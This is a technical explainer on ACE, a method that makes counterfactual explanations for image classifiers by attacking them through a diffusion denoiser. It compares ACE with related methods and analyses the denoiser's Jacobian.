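# Counterfactual images made by attacking a classifier through a diffusion denoiser

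## Counterfactual images, adversarial examples and diffusion denoisers

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The list may have two classes, such as smiling and not smiling, or the thousand object categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network computes these probabilities using millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why it put a photograph in a particular class. One way to try to explain the classification is with a counterfactual image, a second picture very close to the first that the same classifier puts in a different class. If the two pictures differ only at the corners of the mouth, a viewer learns that this region affects whether the classifier outputs "smiling".

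Security researchers have had algorithms for years that easily flip a classifier's decision, but the changes these algorithms make to an image usually look like faint noise or can't be seen at all. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) proposed ACE, a method that keeps the attack algorithm and puts a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the classifier. The diffusion model should filter out the invisible noise, so that only a visible and meaningful change can flip the decision. The main dispute about this family of methods is whether the diffusion model does this or only makes the misleading part of the change harder to spot.

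### Counterfactual images

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, brought counterfactuals into the debate over automated decisions because they wanted explanations that an ordinary person could use. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have granted it if the applicant had earned £45,000. This explains how the decision depends on outside facts without describing the algorithm's inner workings. An ideal counterfactual changes those facts as little as possible, an idea that draws on philosophical work on the "closest possible world" in which something is different.

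Stated as mathematics, the classifier $f$ stays fixed and the search runs over inputs. Given an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, Wachter and colleagues look for the $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The squared term shrinks as the output nears the desired output $y'$, and $d$ measures how far $x'$ has moved from $x$. They raise the weight $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. The result depends heavily on the choice of $d$. When they tried plain squared distance on data about law students, the solver set a yes-or-no race variable to fractions and negative numbers. They recommend instead summing the absolute differences, each divided by its variable's typical spread, because this tends to leave most variables unchanged.

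With images, $x$ is a long list of pixel values. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, cap the distance rather than charging for it, and maximise the log-probability of the target class $k$:

$$\max_{x}\; \log \hat p_f(k \mid x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x, x_0) \le \epsilon,\;\; x \in [0,1]^d .$$

They also want the result to look like a real photograph and to differ from the original in few places. Definitions differ on how much of this they require. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), any image that changes the classification counts in principle, and closeness to the original only determines how good it is. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) also requires that only a few semantic features change, meaning features that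 make sense to a person, such as hair colour.

Under the stricter definition, which is the useful one for explanation, a counterfactual image is a version of an input image that has been changed as little as possible, in a way people can understand, so that the classifier puts it in another class. Most of the problems described below arise because neither formula above has a term for realism or for whether people can understand the change.

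### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed so that the classifier's decision flips although nothing relevant to the class has changed for a human viewer. The usual way to compute one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the basis of a training method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For an attack towards a target class $y'$, each step reads

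$$x_{s} = P_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_{s-1} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_{s-1}, y')\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that falls as the classifier becomes more confident in $y'$. Its gradient shows which way to change each pixel to lower the loss. PGD usually keeps only the sign of that gradient, so every pixel moves by the same small amount $\alpha$, some up and some down. The projection $P$ then brings the image back within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original if it has moved too far. An attacker can also drop this limit and let the image move further from the original.

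Madry and colleagues found that PGD runs from many random starting points end at similar optima. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) recounts that they therefore regarded PGD as the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

### How far the two problems coincide

Wachter and colleagues noticed that adversarial attacks resemble the counterfactual search. The DeepFool attack, for example, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, which they call "a counterfactual by a different name". They saw two practical differences. Attack algorithms tend to make small changes to very many variables, whereas an explanation should change few. Attacked images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so the world they describe is close to ours but hardly possible. Wachter and colleagues thought that counterfactuals for images would stay unreliable until researchers could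 better characterise the space of real images.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, agrees that one optimisation problem produces both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but denies that they are the same, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. If a classifier of handwritten digits gave every image its true label, a search starting from a 3 would still find a nearest image with another label, such as a 9 that looks much like the 3. That image would be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly.

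Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, which is that closeness to the original input matters more for counterfactuals than for adversarial examples. An attack works just as well if the changed input is slightly further away. A counterfactual that is further away than necessary explains less, because it may include changes that had no effect on the decision. For example, a loan applicant whose counterfactual has both a higher salary and a different gender could wrongly conclude that gender mattered.

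The perfect-classifier argument seems right, and it means that the true label distinguishes a counterfactual image from an adversarial example. That label comes from human judgement, which an optimiser has no access to, so the same code can return either one, depending on what lies near the starting point.

Searching for the nearest image that a classifier labels differently mostly returns adversarial examples. Freiesleben suggests this is because training images fill a tiny part of the space of all pixel arrays, the classes are few, and examples of different classes lie far apart. The nearest point with another label is therefore likely to fall where the classifier has had no training data and extrapolates badly. The search is easier for loan applications, which have only a handful of variables that depend on one another in simple ways.

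*Counterfactual Training* (2026) explicitly departs from Freiesleben's criterion of misclassification and treats an adversarial example as a change too small to perceive. The two criteria give different results for changes that are visible but irrelevant to the class, such as a logo stamped on a photograph. If the logo flips the decision, the result is adversarial by Freiesleben's criterion but not by the imperceptibility criterion. The definition given above follows Freiesleben. Such a picture would still be useful to a developer looking for faults in a classifier.

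### Why attacking an ordinary classifier produces noise

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a toy dataset that shows how a tiny change can have a large effect. Every example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. A further $d$ features each follow a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is very small. Any one of these $d$ features barely helps predict $y$. But their average has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt d$, so with $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$ a classifier that takes the sign of their average is right more than 99% of the time.

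When $d = 10{,}000$, each weak feature leans towards the label by 0.03, with a random spread of 1. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse all of these leans, reducing the averaging classifier's accuracy to below 1%. Someone comparing the original and attacked versions feature by feature would notice nothing unusual. PGD similarly makes thousands of tiny, coordinated changes to a photograph. The weak features are *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the class in the data but that a tiny, often invisible change can reverse.

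Boreiko and colleagues ran their search on real photographs, using a ResNet50, a standard network, trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet. The network reached high confidence in the target class without any feature of that class appearing in the picture. The search had produced a "closest" image with the new label, but this image fails as an explanation because a viewer still can't tell whether the network relies on fur, background or something else.

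Researchers disagree about how well the toy dataset describes real networks, and Freiesleben sets out several rival theories of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues placed these examples in regions of very low probability, where training data hardly ever fall. Tanay and Griffin placed them slightly outside the real data, next to a tilted decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues attributed them to non-robust features that are present in the training images and genuinely predict the class.

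The disagreement matters for any method that relies on a denoiser, because a denoiser moves an image back towards real data. If misleading changes lie outside the real data, this should remove them. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right, at least some of the misleading patterns occur in real photographs, and there is no obvious reason why a denoiser trained on those photographs would remove them.

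### Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

One way out is to change the classifier. Adversarial training replaces the usual goal, low loss on the training images, with low loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y;\theta)\Big].$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the small changes that should make no difference. For each image, PGD searches for the $\delta$ in $\Delta$ that most increases the loss, and training then updates the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the changed images. On the toy data, a classifier trained this way stops using the thousands of weak features and relies on the single strong one.

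Attacks on robust classifiers, by contrast, can produce images that resemble the target class. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* by running PGD towards a chosen class on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. With a classifier trained on horses and zebras, the attack added stripes to horses. They explain that adversarial training stops small changes from swaying the output, so any change that does sway it must be large enough to see. Boreiko and colleagues also found that robust networks, unlike non-robust ones, became confident only after meaningful features of the target class had appeared.

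Even visible changes may not be genuine, though. Santurkar and colleagues also generated images from scratch. Their images scored 259 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that a second classifier labels confidently, against 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. They did far worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images statistically with real ones, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their samples being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to carry over from one classifier to another. Boreiko and colleagues showed 18 machine-learning researchers their best type of counterfactual for 94 target images. The researchers found meaningful features of the target class in 63.1% of cases but called the picture realistic in only 38.2%.

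The larger objection is that a counterfactual computed on a robust classifier may not explain the decisions of an ordinary one, such as a hospital might use, because adversarial training is meant to change what a classifier responds to. It also often makes the classifier less accurate. The robust network that Boreiko and colleagues used classifies 57.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 76.0% for an ordinary ResNet50, and the ImageNet model of Santurkar and colleagues classifies 45% correctly.

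Tsipras and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable on the toy data. Any classifier with accuracy $1-\delta$ has accuracy at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ under attack, where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on clean data is right at most 19% of the time under attack. The theorem covers only that dataset. On real images, they measured a similar loss when they trained on full datasets, but adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy when there were few training examples.

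Findings from a robust model sometimes carry over to an ordinary one. Boreiko and colleagues noticed text-like marks in their counterfactuals for Granny Smith apples and traced them to the training set, where 53 of the 1,300 Granny Smith photographs have the watermark of the stock-photo agency iStockphoto. When they added that watermark to test images, the ordinary ResNet50's precision for the class (the share of its "Granny Smith" predictions that are correct) fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. But they needed this separate experiment to show that the ordinary network had the weakness too.

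A compromise is to use only the robust model's gradients. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) take the gradient of a robust classifier and adjust it to lie within a fixed angle of the gradient of the classifier under study. Each step then still raises the target probability of the classifier under study, at least locally. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports a problem with this method. It still produced meaningful changes when applied to a random classifier, whose gradients carry no meaning, so in that case the meaning can only have come from the robust classifier.

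### The image manifold

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers. Choosing them at random almost always produces static. Realistic images of a given kind, such as faces, occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and researchers call that part the image manifold. Small movements along the manifold turn one plausible face into another. Most other movements lead off it and produce unrealistic images.

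Freiesleben reprints a handwritten 0 with stray dots around it, which a digit classifier labels as a 5. The dots illustrate an *off-manifold* adversarial change, because people do not write zeros like that. A photograph of a bell pepper from Boreiko and colleagues illustrates an *on-manifold* one. Their robust classifier assigned "bell pepper" a probability of 0.95, but when the iStockphoto watermark was added, it assigned "Granny Smith" 0.65. The change is on-manifold because watermarked photographs are realistic, and it is adversarial because the photograph still shows a bell pepper.

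This suggests leaving the classifier unchanged and restricting the search to the manifold. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) do this directly by attacking a compact representation of the image, a short list of numbers from which a generative model rebuilds the picture. ACE attacks the pixels instead and relies on a filter to bring the image back to the manifold. There is reason to expect either method to remove the dots, but not the watermark or any fainter pattern that also occurs in real photographs.

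### Diffusion models and the denoising filter

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual destruction of images by noise. The forward process shrinks the image slightly at each step and adds a little Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$. The steps combine into one formula, so one can jump from the clean image $x_0$ straight to level $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-\beta_k).$$

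The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ starts near 1 and falls towards 0, at which point only noise is left. In training, a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ receives noisy images and learns to predict the noise in them. Its prediction yields a mean $\mu_t(x_t)$ for the slightly cleaner image one level down, and the reverse process samples

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t(x_t) + \Sigma_t(x_t)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

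with $\Sigma_t$ setting how much fresh randomness enters. Repeated from pure noise down to $t = 0$, these steps generate a new image.

The *denoising filter*, written $F_\tau$, adds noise to an existing image with the forward formula, up to a chosen noise level $\tau$, then runs the reverse steps from $\tau$ back to zero. At a low $\tau$ the model keeps the picture's layout and redraws the fine detail, but at a high $\tau$ the output may show a different person. Defenders use the same operation, called purification, to clean attacked images before classifying them. ACE uses it to explain the classifier, by searching for an image whose filtered version the classifier puts in the target class.

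Jeanneret and colleagues want the filter to remove the high-frequency detail typical of attacks and to return images that resemble the training data without distorting the input. The intuition behind the first goal is that the added noise hides the perturbation. If $\bar\alpha_\tau = 0.9$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 per pixel, while a perturbation of 0.03 shrinks to 0.028. But a hidden signal can still be recovered. In the toy data of Tsipras and colleagues, each feature's mean shifts by only 0.03 under noise with a standard deviation of 1, yet pooling ten thousand features easily recovers the shift. So the noise alone does little to ensure that the perturbation is removed, and much depends on what the network restores as it denoises.

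Augustin and colleagues had already encountered a version of this problem when they steered a diffusion model with the gradients of an ordinary classifier, a Swin transformer. Although the classifier received a denoised estimate of the image at every step, the changes were still tiny and resembled adversarial examples. In one case, the transformer gave a barely altered image of a ladybird a 0.99 probability of being a weevil. This result does not directly apply to ACE, because their estimate came from a single pass through the network, whereas $F_\tau$ runs the whole chain of reverse steps.

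## The procedure step by step: attack, denoise, mask, repaint

There are two orders in which one can combine an attack with a denoising filter. The simpler one is to attack the bare classifier and then denoise the finished result once:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} L_{class}(x'; y'), \qquad \text{output: } F_\tau(x^*).$$

Here $L_{class}(x'; y')$ is the classifier's loss on the image $x'$ for the target class $y'$. The search does not use the filter, which is applied only afterwards. DiffPure, the purification method of Nie, Guo and colleagues, uses this order. It suits a defender, who wants the original class back, but it is a poor way to produce explanations because a filter that works will undo the change of class when it removes the perturbation.

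The other order, which ACE uses, applies the filter during the attack. The attack minimises $L_{class}(F_\tau(x'); y')$, so every gradient passes back through the denoiser to the pixels. In their slides, Jeanneret and colleagues describe this as "we attack the image before its filtering process". The filter and the classifier form one network, and the attack has to find a change to the input that still flips the class after denoising.

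### The attack loop

ACE's first stage produces the pre-explanation, an intermediate image that still needs masking and repainting. Jeanneret and colleagues define it as the solution of

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; L_{class}(F_\tau(x'); y') + \lambda_d\, d(x', x).$$

$L_{class}$ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. The distance $d$ keeps $x'$ near the original image $x$, and the constant $\lambda_d$ sets the weight of this distance.

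The classifier receives the filtered image $F_\tau(x')$, but the distance compares the original with the unfiltered $x'$, so the objective doesn't penalise changes made by the filter. ACE's second stage is meant to deal with those changes.

The search starts with $x'$ as a copy of $x$ and repeats the following steps 50 times:

1. Draw new Gaussian noise and add it to $x'$, up to noise level $\tau$.
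2. Run the diffusion model's reverse steps from $\tau$ down to zero, which gives $F_\tau(x')$.
3. Pass the result to the classifier and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate, that is, work out how the loss depends on each pixel of $x'$, going back through the classifier and then through all the denoising steps.
5. Take one PGD step on $x'$.

The filtered image from step 2 is used only to compute the gradient. The next round starts from the unfiltered $x'$, with the latest PGD step added.

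Each round uses new noise, so the denoiser filters the image slightly differently each time. A perturbation that works with one draw of noise may fail with the next, so the changes that accumulate over 50 rounds should mostly be ones that work with many draws. This makes the attack more reliable, but it doesn't by itself make the changes more meaningful, since an adversarial pattern could also work with many draws.

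### Settings for the attack

Jeanneret and colleagues use different settings for different kinds of picture. CelebA and CelebA HQ contain celebrity faces, and the classifier predicts whether a person is smiling or young. BDD100k and BDD-OIA contain street scenes, and the classifier predicts whether a car should drive forward or slow down. For ImageNet, they try a few pairs of similar animals.

| Dataset | Image size | Denoising steps used / in the full chain | Share of the chain | Mask threshold with $\ell_1$ | Mask threshold with $\ell_2$ |
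|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 128 × 128 | 5 / 50 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| CelebA HQ | 256 × 256 | 5 / 25 | 20% | 0.15 | 0.10 (smile), 0.05 (age) |
| BDD100k, BDD-OIA | 512 × 256 | 5 / 100 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet | 256 × 256 | 5 / 25 | 20% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The filter always takes five denoising steps, but the amount of noise it adds depends on the dataset. The diffusion model for CelebA learned 500 noise levels. Undoing a tenth of them one at a time would take 50 passes through the network, and backpropagating through that many passes needs a great deal of memory. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore use *re-spacing*, in which the model moves through its noise levels in larger jumps and the images lose some quality. The whole chain takes 50 jumps on CelebA and 25 on CelebA HQ, so five jumps cover a tenth of the chain on CelebA and a fifth on CelebA HQ.

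Since ACE never goes far into the diffusion chain, its model only has to clean up slightly noisy images, not generate them from pure noise. For the street scenes, Jeanneret and colleagues trained a diffusion model on only the first 250 of 1,000 noise levels, which allowed them to use a smaller network.

They chose $\tau$ by trial and error so that an image and its filtered version looked alike and the classifier put both in the same class. The second condition matters because if the filter alone could turn a frown into a smile, nobody could tell how much of the final change was due to the classifier.

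Both conditions only prevent $\tau$ from being too high. Neither tests whether $\tau$ is high enough to remove an adversarial perturbation. We can therefore infer from the chosen values that the filter does little damage to ordinary images, but not how well it cleans attacked ones.

Jeanneret and colleagues add that a user can adjust all these settings for a single image, and that their own values are rough estimates. This is convenient, but a user who adjusts the settings until the result looks sensible is choosing an explanation for its plausibility, and it may not be the right one for that classifier.

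The PGD attack has no size limit $\epsilon$. An attacker normally sets one to keep the perturbation invisible, but ACE needs visible changes. In practice, the number and size of the steps still limit the attack. In the released code, the default step is 1/255 of the full range of pixel values, so 50 steps can move a pixel by at most 50/255, or about a fifth of the range, although the denoiser may strengthen a change that the attack has begun.

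Jeanneret and colleagues chose PGD because it is common and strong. They also tried the Carlini-Wagner attack, another standard method, and plain gradient descent, which uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign. Both produced meaningful changes and succeeded as often as PGD, but they needed twice as many iterations. So the choice of attack seems to affect mainly the running time, and the changes must be visible because of the filter or the distance term.

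ACE measures distance with either $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute pixel differences, or $\ell_2$, the Euclidean distance. The weight $\lambda_d$ is 0.001 for $\ell_1$ and 0.1 for $\ell_2$. Jeanneret and colleagues set both weights by looking at the results. They found that $\ell_1$ gives small, local edits and $\ell_2$ gives broader ones.

The gradients show why. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the classification loss at pixel value $i$. With $\ell_1$, PGD follows the sign of

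$$g_i + 0.001\cdot\mathrm{sign}(x'_i - x_i).$$

Wherever $|g_i|$ is below 0.001, the distance term determines the sign, and a pixel that has moved away goes back in the next round. Only pixels with a stronger effect on the loss can get more than one step away from the original. With $\ell_2$, the distance term's pull on each pixel depends on that pixel's share of the total change. If all 49,152 numbers in a CelebA image have changed equally, the pull on each is $0.1/\sqrt{49{,}152}$, or about 0.00045, which is less than half the pull under $\ell_1$. The $\ell_2$ version therefore penalizes widespread faint changes less. Attacks on bare classifiers also produce such changes, which is a reason to be somewhat more wary of this version.

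Memory is a problem even with five denoising steps, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every pass through the denoiser until it has computed the gradient for that pass. For users with smaller graphics cards, Jeanneret and colleagues added *gradient checkpointing*, which saves memory but takes longer because it stores only some of these results and recomputes the others during backpropagation. A setting controls how many denoising steps the program handles at a time, and they strongly recommend processing one image with a higher value rather than several images with a value of one.

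### The mask and RePaint

The filter redraws the whole picture, including parts that have nothing to do with the class. Jeanneret and colleagues note that when the target is a smile, denoising may also change the hairstyle. A viewer might then conclude that the classifier uses hair to detect smiles. The second stage of ACE is meant to prevent this by keeping the original pixels wherever the attack changed little.

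It first makes a map of the differences between the pre-explanation $x'$ and the original $x$. At each position it adds up the absolute differences over the colour channels, then divides by the largest value in the image, so that the map runs from 0 to 1. Next comes *dilation*, which gives every position the highest value found in a square of 15 by 15 pixels around it. Finally, a threshold $u$ turns the map into a mask:

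$$m = 1 \;\text{ where }\; \mathrm{dilate}_{15}\!\left(\frac{\sum_c |x'_c - x_c|}{\max \sum_c |x'_c - x_c|}\right) > u, \qquad m = 0 \;\text{ elsewhere.}$$

ACE may edit the positions where $m = 1$. Dilation ensures that the editable area surrounds the change rather than consisting of scattered pixels. One isolated pixel above the threshold makes a square of 225 pixels editable, or 1.4% of a CelebA image. The square is the same size for every dataset, so it covers under 0.2% of the much larger street scenes.

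Because the differences are divided by the largest one, the threshold is relative to the strongest change in that particular image. If the attack found a perturbation too faint to see, the mask would still let its strongest parts through. If the perturbation were spread evenly, the mask would cover the entire picture.

To fill the masked area, Jeanneret and colleagues adapt RePaint, a technique that Lugmayr and colleagues developed for completing pictures with missing parts. They add noise to the pre-explanation up to level $\tau$ and call the result $x_\tau$. Then, at each level $t$ on the way down, they build a collage

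$$x'_t = m \cdot x_t + (1-m)\cdot x^i_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the current noisy reconstruction and $x^i_t$ is the original image with noise of level $t$. The diffusion model denoises this collage by one step, and the next collage replaces everything outside the mask again. The inside and outside of the mask always have the same amount of noise, so the network can treat the collage as one noisy photograph and smooth the join between the two parts.

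Jeanneret and colleagues describe the final image as identical to the original outside the mask and very similar to the pre-explanation inside it. Their printed algorithm doesn't quite guarantee an exact match outside the mask, because it ends with a denoising step that can alter pixels anywhere. The released code finally copies the original pixels back into that area. The program also saves the pre-explanation. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that a user can then rerun the second stage without repeating the attack, so trying another threshold takes little computation.

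The flip counts as a success if the classifier puts the final image in the target class without the filter that the attack could rely on. Repainting can't serve as an independent check on the attack, though, because the masked area has just come out of the same diffusion model, over the same number of re-spaced steps. Over 50 rounds, the attack searched for changes that survive this treatment, so an adversarial pattern that got through the filter then would probably get through repainting too.

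### How DiME steers the diffusion model instead

A year before ACE, the same three researchers had published a method that uses the diffusion model in another way. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed DiME, which leaves the input pixels alone and interferes with the denoising process. It adds noise to the original photograph up to step 60 of 200, then denoises it while pushing every step towards the target class:

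$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\, g_t,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big).$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image at level $t$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the diffusion model's usual mean and variance. $g_t$ is the gradient of a loss that combines the classification loss with penalties for departing from the original image. When $t$ reaches zero, the image is the finished counterfactual. ACE instead leaves the denoising process as it is and changes its input.

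The hard part is obtaining $g_t$, because the classifier was trained only on clean photographs and $z_t$ is noisy. Earlier work on guided diffusion trained a special classifier on noisy images, but that does not help someone who wants to explain an existing classifier. At every step, DiME instead runs the ordinary, unguided reverse process from $z_t$ all the way to a clean image $x_t$, and gives that image to the classifier.

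Jeanneret and colleagues tested whether this helped on a small random sample of faces. DiME reached a flip rate (the share of images that end up in the target class) of 97.9%. Applying the classifier directly to the noisy $z_t$ gave only 19.7%, and using the gradient of the original photograph throughout, which ignores the guidance already applied, gave 70.0%. Noising and denoising with no guidance still flipped 8.6% of the images. This last figure shows that the second condition on ACE's $\tau$ matters, because a filter that reaches 30% of the way into the chain changes the class of some faces even without an attack.

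Backpropagating from $x_t$ to $z_t$ would mean going back through as many as 60 passes of the network, which Jeanneret and colleagues ruled out because of the memory needed. They used a shortcut. Solving the forward formula for the clean image, with the noise held fixed, shows that $x_t$ changes by $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ for each unit of change in $z_t$, so that

$$g_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{x_t} \tilde L(x_t),$$

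with $\tilde L$ for the combined loss on the clean image. They justify this by pointing out that training fits the reverse process to the forward one. It is a rough approximation, all the same. A denoiser uses the surroundings of a pixel to decide what the pixel should be, whereas the shortcut sends the gradient at each pixel straight back to the same pixel.

### What the two methods cost

DiME saves memory but is slow. It needs 60 passes to reach a clean image at level 60, 59 at level 59, and so on down to 1. The total is 1,830, which agrees with the roughly 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report for one explanation. If the class hasn't flipped by the end, DiME starts again with a higher weight on the classification loss, working through 8, 10 and 15 before it stops.

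Jeanneret and colleagues report that ACE uses about 500 diffusion iterations per explanation. Fifty rounds of five denoising steps make only 250, so they probably also count the backward passes through the network. They report that ACE is 3.6 times as fast as DiME, which matches the ratio of 1,800 to 500 iterations.

An independent comparison found a somewhat larger gain in speed. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on 1,000 CelebA images, with smiling as the target, on a graphics card with 32 GB of memory. DiME took 35,034 seconds (about 35 per image) and the $\ell_1$ version of ACE took 7,413 (about 7.4 per image), making ACE 4.7 times as fast. But with five images processed at a time, ACE's peak memory use was 12,543 MB, against 962 MB for DiME. Most of this thirteenfold difference must come from backpropagating through the denoiser, which DiME avoids.

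ACE is no longer fast by current standards. MaskDiME, the method Guo and colleagues propose, steers the denoising as DiME does but estimates the clean image in a single pass. It processed the same 1,000 images in 1,147 seconds and used about as little memory as DiME. The drawback is that its gradients, like DiME's, don't pass through the denoiser.

Guo and colleagues also criticise ACE for computing its mask once and keeping it fixed during repainting. They think this works badly for changes of shape such as facial expressions, where the area that matters shifts as the face changes. Their method, MaskDiME, computes a new mask at every step from the classifier's gradients. A fixed mask made its images less realistic, raising their Fréchet Inception Distance from 0.71 to 4.21. The objection probably applies less to ACE than this result suggests, because MaskDiME has to create the new expression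 with the mask already applied, whereas ACE's attack makes the change before the mask is computed.

### Which image the gradient belongs to

The published description of ACE contradicts itself about step 4 of the attack loop. In the text of their supplement, Jeanneret and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the input image, "all the way through the τ steps of the diffusion model", but the pseudocode on the next page takes it with respect to the filtered image. The pseudocode also returns the filtered image as the pre-explanation.

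These are two different algorithms. Let $z = F_\tau(x')$ be the filtered image, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how each pixel of $z$ responds to each pixel of $x'$. Leaving out the distance term, the two versions use

$$g_{\text{text}} = J^\top \nabla_z L_{class}(z; y'), \qquad g_{\text{pseudocode}} = \nabla_z L_{class}(z; y').$$

The pseudocode version computes the classifier's gradient at the denoiser's output but doesn't backpropagate it through the denoiser. The gradient would then not reflect which changes to $x'$ survive filtering.

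The released code shows that the text is correct. It joins the diffusion model and the classifier into a single model and attacks that. If no gradient passed through the denoising steps, the checkpointing option that Jeanneret and colleagues provide would be pointless, and ACE would not need thirteen times as much memory as DiME. The code also has an option to use DiME's shortcut, which is close to the pseudocode version. ACE adds the noise to $x'$ itself, which multiplies the gradient by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}$. This cancels the factor $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}$ in the shortcut and leaves $\nabla_z L_{class}$, as in the pseudocode. The option is off by default, and a comment beside it advises against using it.

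The evidence suggests that the first stage returns the unfiltered $x'$. Jeanneret and colleagues show the pre-explanation and the filtered explanation as two separate pictures on their project page. In their slides, they note that the attack changes only one part of the image, while the filtering modifies all of it. A mask based on the filtered image would therefore include the hair and the background, which the second stage is supposed to protect.

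The mistake in the pseudocode is most likely just carelessness, since the loop counter is also the wrong way round and the loop as printed would never end. But anyone who programmed ACE from the pseudocode alone would get a method that needs less computation and never uses the denoiser's own gradient, so its results would be poor evidence about ACE.

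## What the denoiser does to the attack gradient

ACE's attack gradient contains the factor $J^\top$, the transpose of the denoiser's Jacobian, which is the matrix describing how each output pixel responds to each input pixel. The attack can only use the parts of the classifier's gradient that multiplication by $J^\top$ doesn't remove. $J$ has no explicit formula for a learned network, but it has an exact one for an ideal denoiser, and that formula explains why this filtering tends to produce visible changes and when it doesn't.

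### The Jacobian of an ideal denoiser

Take a clean image $x$ and add Gaussian noise, so that $y = x + \sigma\epsilon$. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy $y$. The denoiser with the smallest average squared error returns the average of these candidates, weighted by how probable each one is:

$$D(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = y + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p_\sigma(y).$$

Here $p_\sigma$ is the probability density of noisy images. The second equality is Tweedie's formula, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as a nudge of size $\sigma^2$ towards more probable noisy images.

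To get the Jacobian, differentiate the average. Each candidate $x$ has a weight proportional to $p(x)\exp(-\|y-x\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. When $y$ moves, the logarithm of this weight changes at the rate $(x-y)/\sigma^2$, so candidates that lie in the direction of the move gain weight and the others lose it. After normalising the weights, this gives

$$J = \frac{\partial D}{\partial y} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[xx^\top \mid y] - \mathbb{E}[x\mid y]\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]^\top}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x \mid y)}{\sigma^2}.$$

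The numerator is the *posterior covariance*, which measures how much the candidates differ and in which directions. *Score-Based Turbo Message Passing for Plug-and-Play Compressive Image Recovery* (2025) states an equivalent result, $\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid y) = \sigma^2 I + \sigma^4\nabla^2\log p_\sigma(y)$. Dividing both sides by $\sigma^2$ gives the derivative of Tweedie's formula.

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so the gradient that reaches the pixels is $\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid y)\,\nabla L/\sigma^2$. Along each principal direction of the covariance, the denoiser multiplies the gradient by a *gain*, which is the posterior variance in that direction divided by $\sigma^2$. If the candidates hardly differ along some direction, the gain is close to zero and the attack receives almost no gradient there.

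When the data are Gaussian with variance $\lambda$ along a direction, the gain is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2}.$$

It is close to 1 where images vary much more than the noise, and about $\lambda/\sigma^2$ where they vary much less. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the matrix version of this result in *Denoising as Projection*. They interpret the denoiser as a softened projection onto the data that also pulls its output towards the centre of the data, more strongly as the noise increases.

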